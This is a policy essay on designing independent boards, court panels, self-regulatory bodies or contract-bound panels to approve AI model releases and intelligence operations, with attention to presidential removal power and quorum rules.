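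Working like a court doesn't seem to be enough to protect a board's members from dismissal. Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had dismissed from the National Labor Relations Board, argued that its members work like appeal judges. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in October, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). The refusal leaves in place a decision that the president could dismiss her, though it isn't a ruling on her argument. Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, are also challenging dismissals. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports that a full appeals court agreed in June to hear two of them.

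Appointing a federal judge to an executive board wouldn't protect her seat on it. The Chief Justice sat on two such boards in the 1790s, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the president could have removed him from the boards, though not from his judgeship.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that would give members of the minority party a veto. On a five-member board with three members from the president's party, for example, an approval could require four votes. These rules slow a board down and may stop it from acting.

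A quorum rule also needs to specify what happens when the board has too few members. If the intelligence services can't act without approval, a president who empties the board stops his own operations, so he has a reason to fill the seats. France's rule has the opposite effect, because the prime minister may go ahead when the commission gives no advice in time. If companies also needed the board's approval to release models, a president could block every new model by leaving the board without a quorum. A judge, or substitutes the Senate had already confirmed, could decide on releases instead.

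### Judges, a private body or a contract

Judges with tenure have the strongest protection against removal in the United States. A president can't remove the surveillance court's members because they belong to the judicial branch. But the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding cases and controversies, and surveillance orders fit within that limit partly because they resemble search warrants. Congress could probably have judges approve AI systems that search Americans' data in the same way. Approving a cyberattack abroad or the release of an AI model looks much less like issuing a warrant, so an applicant could challenge the whole arrangement in court.

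A self-regulatory body of the kind Hassabis proposes would employ private staff, whom the president couldn't dismiss directly, but it would still depend on the government agency that oversaw it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't make the final decision on such a penalty. An AI company that lost before a private board would therefore probably be able to appeal to a government agency, whose leaders the president could dismiss after *Slaughter*. The board would also have to resist pressure from the companies that funded it.

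The rule in *Slaughter* would not apply to a panel created by contract. A company could promise not to release a frontier model without the panel's consent, give the panel's members fixed terms and put several years of their pay into a trust, much as Meta did for its Oversight Board. The panel wouldn't need a statute and could start work within months.

The contract would be hard to enforce if only the company and the panel signed it, because the company could break it and expect the panel not to sue. It would be safer to add outside parties with a reason to enforce it, such as large customers or a state attorney general, and to require their consent to any amendment. The contract could also require the company to pay a charity for each unapproved release, in an amount large enough to matter to a company that expected to earn billions from the model.

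A contract of this kind works better for company releases than for government operations. An AI supplier could require an independent panel's approval before the military used its model for certain tasks, but the Pentagon can usually end a contract when it wants to and buy from a supplier that doesn't require a panel. The requirement would be more useful if all the leading suppliers imposed it, but agreeing to do so without the government's permission might be risky under competition law.
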